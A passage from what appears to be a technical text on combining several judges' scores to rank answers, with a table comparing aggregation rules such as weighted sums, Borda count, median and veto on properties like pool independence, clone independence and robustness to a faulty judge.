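A developer could give two identical judges half of one judge's weight each. Gustafsson's discussion of when two states count as the same suggests treating judges as duplicates only if they would agree on every possible answer. If the developer checks only the current answers, adding an answer on which the judges differ would change their weights, and the rule would lose pool independence.

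The table assumes that judges score each answer on its own and that all weights are positive. It includes the median judge's score, which limits the influence of any one judge. "Units" means that stretching one judge's scale without adjusting the rule doesn't change the result. "Unanimity" means that an answer ranks higher if every judge scores it higher. Clones can have different scores, so a rule based on scores may let a much better clone win.

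| Rule | Pool independence | Clone independence | Units | Unanimity | One faulty judge | Duplicated judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weighted sum | Yes | If clones score the same | No | Yes | Limited only if scores have a cap | No |
| Min-max | No | If clones score the same | Yes | Yes | Limited by its weight | No |
| Z-scores | No | No | Yes | Yes | Weak limit in large pools | No |
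| Borda count | No | No | Yes | Yes | Limited by the pool's size | No |
| Pairwise majority | If there are no cycles | If there are no cycles | Yes | Yes | Limited to one vote per pair | No |
| Frozen percentiles, added | Yes | If clones score the same | After rescoring the references | Can tie | Limited by its weight | No |
| Baseline formula | Yes | If clones score the same | No | Yes | Limited only if its scores are too high | No |
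| Median score | Yes | If clones score the same | No | Yes | Yes, if the others broadly agree | No |
| Lowest score | Yes | If clones score the same | No | Yes | No protection if its scores are too low | Yes |
| Veto | Yes | If clones score the same | No | Can tie | No protection if it rejects too much | Yes |
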